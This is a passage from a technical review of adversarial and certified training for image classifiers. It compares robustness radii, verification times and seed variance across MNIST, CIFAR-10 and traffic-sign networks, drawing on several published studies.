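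Bosman and colleagues also attacked the networks with PGD on the full test set, which gives upper bounds on robust accuracy. At distance 0.2, the bounds for relu_4_1024 are 64.7% with single-step training and 68.0% with PGD training. At 0.3, they are 15.4% and 63.2%. Since the single-step version is almost 20 percentage points more accurate on unchanged images, the two curves probably cross a little below 0.2.

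The shape of the distribution also changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had accepted a log-normal shape for both ordinary networks, but it rejected this shape for the retrained ones in all but one case, the training images of relu_4_1024 after PGD training. About 81% of the images that this network classifies correctly withstand PGD at 0.3, although the mean radius is 0.290. Most radii therefore seem to be above the mean, with a tail of short ones below it. This may explain the rejections, because a log-normal distribution has its long tail above the mean. The inference fails only if the attack missed more than about 60% of the vulnerable images, which has happened on one PGD-trained MNIST network.

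The shape changed differently on other networks. For the smaller traffic-sign network, the test rejected a log-normal shape after ordinary training but accepted it after both kinds of adversarial training. Each network was tested on fewer than 100 images, and many radii are known only as intervals, so these changes are weak evidence of a general pattern.

Radii again did not differ significantly between training and test images. The mean radius was 7% to 9% lower on test images than on training images after single-step training, and practically the same after PGD training, but the samples were too small to show whether that contrast is real.

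### Convolutional networks

The results for two convolutional MNIST networks are more mixed. One version of convSmall was trained with DiffAI. Bosman and colleagues group DiffAI with adversarial training, but it is counted here as certified training because it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The intervals below run from the mean distance proven safe to the mean distance of the nearest adversarial example found.

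| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convSmall | Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.138–0.150 |
| convSmall | Certified (DiffAI) | 97.7% | 0.149–0.155 |
| convSmall | PGD | 99.0% | 0.159–0.196 |
| convMedG | Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127–0.143 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133–0.186 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288–0.324 |

Only PGD training at 0.3 gave a clear improvement, at least doubling the mean radius with no loss of accuracy. For convSmall, the interval after PGD training is just above the one for ordinary training, but the difference could be as small as 0.009. The other two intervals overlap with those for ordinary training. The article is inconsistent, describing only the improvement from training at 0.3 as significant but then reporting that every mean except DiffAI's differs significantly from the mean for ordinary training.

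DiffAI may have changed the spread more than the average. The smallest radius rose from 0.005 to 0.079 on training images and from 0.005 to 0.025 on test images. Only 14.8% of test images withstood PGD at distance 0.2, compared with 21.3% for the ordinary version. If the attack was about equally effective on both versions, DiffAI's certified training narrowed the spread from both ends.

### CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

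For colour images, the measurements gradually stop being exact. The last column of the next table gives the share of correctly classified test images for which the verifier resolved no query at any distance. The means exclude those images.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean radius | No query resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.002–0.010 | 30% |
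| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Single-step | 36.7% | 0.036–0.053 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 51.0% | 0.006–0.029 | 62% |
| Traffic signs, 6 layers | Ordinary | 80.0% | 0.008–0.013 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 6 layers | Single-step | 60.4% | 0.023–0.042 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 6 layers | PGD | 61.3% | at least 0.027 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 7 layers | Ordinary | 79.4% | 0.007–0.017 | 0% |
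| Traffic signs, 7 layers | Single-step | 58.6% | 0.014–0.042 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 7 layers | PGD | 67.3% | 0.015–0.044 | 0% |

(The article gives an average gap of 0.005 for the six-layer network with PGD training. That can't be right, because two thirds of its searches were left with a gap of at least two grey levels, so the table omits the upper end.)

The result is clearest for the six-layer traffic-sign network, where both kinds of adversarial training raised the mean radius above the highest value the ordinary version could have, but lowered accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. The radii probably rose on the seven-layer network too. The intervals there overlap slightly, but the order would reverse only if the ordinary version's true value were close to the top of its interval.

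On CIFAR-10, the single-step interval is well above the ordinary one, but it is based on 17 of 35 images. Images with no resolved queries could have almost any radius. Bosman and colleagues excluded this network from further analysis, partly for that reason and partly because its accuracy was so low.

The convolutional networks were even harder to verify. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the mean proven distance rounds to zero, while the nearest adversarial examples found were only about two grey levels away. For the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the verifier generally couldn't prove robustness even at one grey level, so those results don't show whether robust training helped.

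Longer time limits might not have settled many more of these radii. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 413 queries timed out and more than 15,000 ended in errors. On the convolutional traffic-sign networks, no query timed out and 6,852 ended in errors. Bosman and colleagues name running out of memory as a cause of failure. Each graphics card had 11 gigabytes, so cards with more memory might settle many of these radii.

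### Whether adversarial training makes verification harder

Carlini and colleagues had found adversarially trained networks easier to verify. Within their time limit, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the ordinary one. Bosman and colleagues found the opposite. On the network nn, time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with single-step training and to 178 with PGD training.

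These factors are so large mainly because the ordinary network had only three time-outs. Time per image is a better measure. The first six rows of the table are in processor hours and the rest are in graphics-card hours.

| Network | Training | Time-outs | Hours per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nn | Ordinary | 3 | 1.1 |
| nn | Single-step | 209 | 5.4 |
| nn | PGD | 178 | 4.7 |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 40 | 5.0 |
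| relu_4_1024 | Single-step | 548 | 8.3 |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 227 | 5.7 |
| convSmall | Ordinary | 484 | 2.7 |
| convSmall | Certified (DiffAI) | 156 | 0.8 |
| convSmall | PGD | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| convMedG | Ordinary | 656 | 3.6 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.1 | 2,004 | 10.9 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.3 | 1,537 | 8.1 |

Adversarial training therefore made verification four to five times slower on nn, but PGD training hardly slowed it on relu_4_1024.

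The larger radius is an obvious explanation. The hardest queries are usually those close to the radius, where the verifier can neither find an adversarial example easily nor prove robustness with loose bounds. If training moves the radius from 0.03 to 0.27, those queries cover a much larger box, in which more units can change state.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) sampled 50 random points around MNIST images and counted the ReLUs that changed state. At a fixed distance, far fewer ReLUs changed state in adversarially trained networks than in ordinarily trained ones, and fewer still did in certified networks. An adversarially trained network should therefore be easier to verify at any given distance, but the search for its radius has to go further out.

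One of Carlini and colleagues' checks fits this account. They suspected that the adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLUs, so they counted how many changed state between each image and its adversarial example. The count didn't differ significantly between the two networks, and they rejected the explanation. But the adversarial examples were more than three times as far from their images on the adversarially trained network, so far fewer of its ReLUs changed state per unit of distance. That could explain why its searches were no harder, though not why so many more of them finished.

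Distance alone can't explain Bosman and colleagues' verification times either. For nn and relu_4_1024, PGD training gave larger radii but shorter verification times than single-step training. For convMedG, training at 0.3 likewise gave larger radii and shorter verification times than training at 0.1. The three versions of convSmall have fairly similar mean radii, yet the PGD-trained version took almost four times as long to verify as the ordinary one, while the certified version took less than a third as long as the ordinary one.

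The choice of verifier may explain some of the conflict. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared complete verifiers on 79 networks and found that none was best on every problem and that different verifiers often solved different cases. Reluplex puts off splitting a unit into cases until it has repaired that unit several times, whereas the verifiers in the 2025 study split systematically and compute bounds for each case. An adversarially trained network could be easier to verify with one approach than with the other.

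The networks also differ in size. Carlini and colleagues' network has 72 hidden units, compared with 512 in nn and about 3,000 in relu_4_1024. Running both verifiers on the same pair of networks would separate these explanations. Until then, the results support only the conclusion that adversarial training can make finding a radius either easier or harder, and that certified training made it easier in the one case where Bosman and colleagues tried it.

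### Certified training since 2024

For larger networks, the difference in verifiability is extreme. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with more than ten million weights using eight methods, tuning the settings of each. A complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image couldn't prove the adversarially trained versions robust on any of the first ten images. These networks may still be very robust, but their robustness can only be measured with attacks.

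Certified training has improved a great deal since the networks that Tjeng and colleagues measured. Most current methods combine interval arithmetic, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with an attack, which underestimates it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. TAPS uses interval arithmetic for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel. The table compares PGD training with whichever certified method had the highest proven accuracy. All figures count misclassified images as failures.

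| Dataset and distance | PGD: clean accuracy | PGD: robust accuracy | Certified: clean accuracy | Certified: robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | at most 98.97% | 99.16% | 98.52–98.58% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | at most 93.83% | 98.56% | 93.95–94.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 88.67% | at most 72.41% | 78.82% | 64.41–67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 78.71% | at most 35.93% | 54.28% | 35.41–36.02% |
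| Tiny ImageNet, 1 grey level | 46.78% | at most 33.16% | 35.97% | 27.73–28.49% |

Only the MNIST row at 0.3 gives a definite ranking. The certified network's proven accuracy there is higher than the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack, so the certified network must be more robust. The guaranteed lead is only 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images in 10,000. A network trained with a stronger form of adversarial training reached 95.02% accuracy under attack, so it can't be ranked against the certified network.

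On CIFAR-10 at eight grey levels, the certified network is about as robust as the PGD-trained one could be, but its accuracy on unchanged images is 24 percentage points lower. For an application that rarely faces attacks, that is a lot of accuracy to lose in exchange for a proof of robustness.

Mao and colleagues also counted how many of six certified MNIST networks were proved robust on each test image at radius 0.3. All six were for 9,180 images, and none were for 452. If the networks failed independently, these numbers would be about 6,816 and zero. Misclassification explains only part of the overlap, since at most 126 images can be misclassified by all six. Bosman and colleagues had found only moderate agreement in which images were fragile across ordinarily trained networks. The agreement here seems much stronger, but the six networks share an architecture and a random seed, which probably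 increases it.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) argued that comparing one setting per method is misleading, because each method can trade clean accuracy for proven accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best combinations of the two and checked them with a complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at two grey levels, an older method, CROWN-IBP, improved from 67.60% clean and 57.11% proven accuracy in Mao and colleagues' benchmark to 76.33% and 60.94%. At eight grey levels, plain interval training reached 35.35% proven accuracy, practically the same as the newest methods, so much of the apparent progress at larger distances had come from tuning.

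Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is usual in the field, and then measured the effect of doing so. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Published figures for certified training, including those above, therefore somewhat overstate performance on new images.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) seems to point the other way. On CIFAR-10, it reports proofs for 94% of cases at small distances with PGD training and almost none with interval training. But 94% is higher than the clean accuracy of any robustly trained CIFAR-10 network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, so it is probably a share of only the correctly classified images. The paper's interval training also reached only 78% proven accuracy on MNIST, where well-tuned versions exceed 93% even at a distance of 0.3. The result shows that PGD-trained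 networks can be verifiable at short enough distances, but it is weak evidence against certified training.

Certified training doesn't always close the gap between proofs and attacks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested an interval-trained MNIST network on 300 images at distance 0.2. A leading verifier proved robustness for 81.67% of them and a new certificate for 83.33%, while 86.00% withstood the PGD attack. The new certificate therefore left eight images that were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

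### Networks that differ only in their seed

Most of these comparisons use one network per training method, so chance differences between training runs could affect the rankings. Le and Cao's ten ordinarily trained MNIST networks, which differed only in their seed, show how large such differences can be.

| Distance | Mean share of images with a proof | Standard deviation between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
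| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The mean share falls by 59 points over half a grey level. At that rate, moving every radius by 0.001 changes the share by about 30 points, which is roughly the standard deviation between seeds. Seeds that appear to differ greatly at one fixed distance may therefore have radii that differ by only about a quarter of a grey level.

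The differences between seeds may not reflect differences in the radii. Bosman and colleagues' ordinarily trained convolutional MNIST networks had mean radii of at least 0.127, about 18 times the distance at which Le and Cao's proofs began to fail. If the ten networks have radii of about that size, most of the missing proofs are time-outs, and the seeds mainly changed how much the verifier could prove in five minutes. The adversarial distances for the same images would settle this.

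Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation across seeds was smaller, from 4.9 to 11.8 points, at distances of less than a quarter of a grey level. Networks that did well on one half of the images often did no better than other networks on the other half, with correlations as low as 0.31, so choosing the best seed on one set of images gives little assurance that it will do well on another.

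Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and concluded that such improvements are likely unconvincing. None of the papers had reported confidence intervals, so criticizing their reporting is fair. The comparison is less convincing, because Le and Cao tested networks with ordinary training, while the papers were about methods designed to make robustness provable.

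Certified networks seem to vary much less. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, six certified methods reached between 93.64% and 93.95% proven accuracy on MNIST at 0.3. The methods shared a seed but optimised different losses, so such close agreement would be surprising if small changes in training could move the result by tens of points. But a different seed could easily reverse a guaranteed lead of 0.12 points over PGD training.
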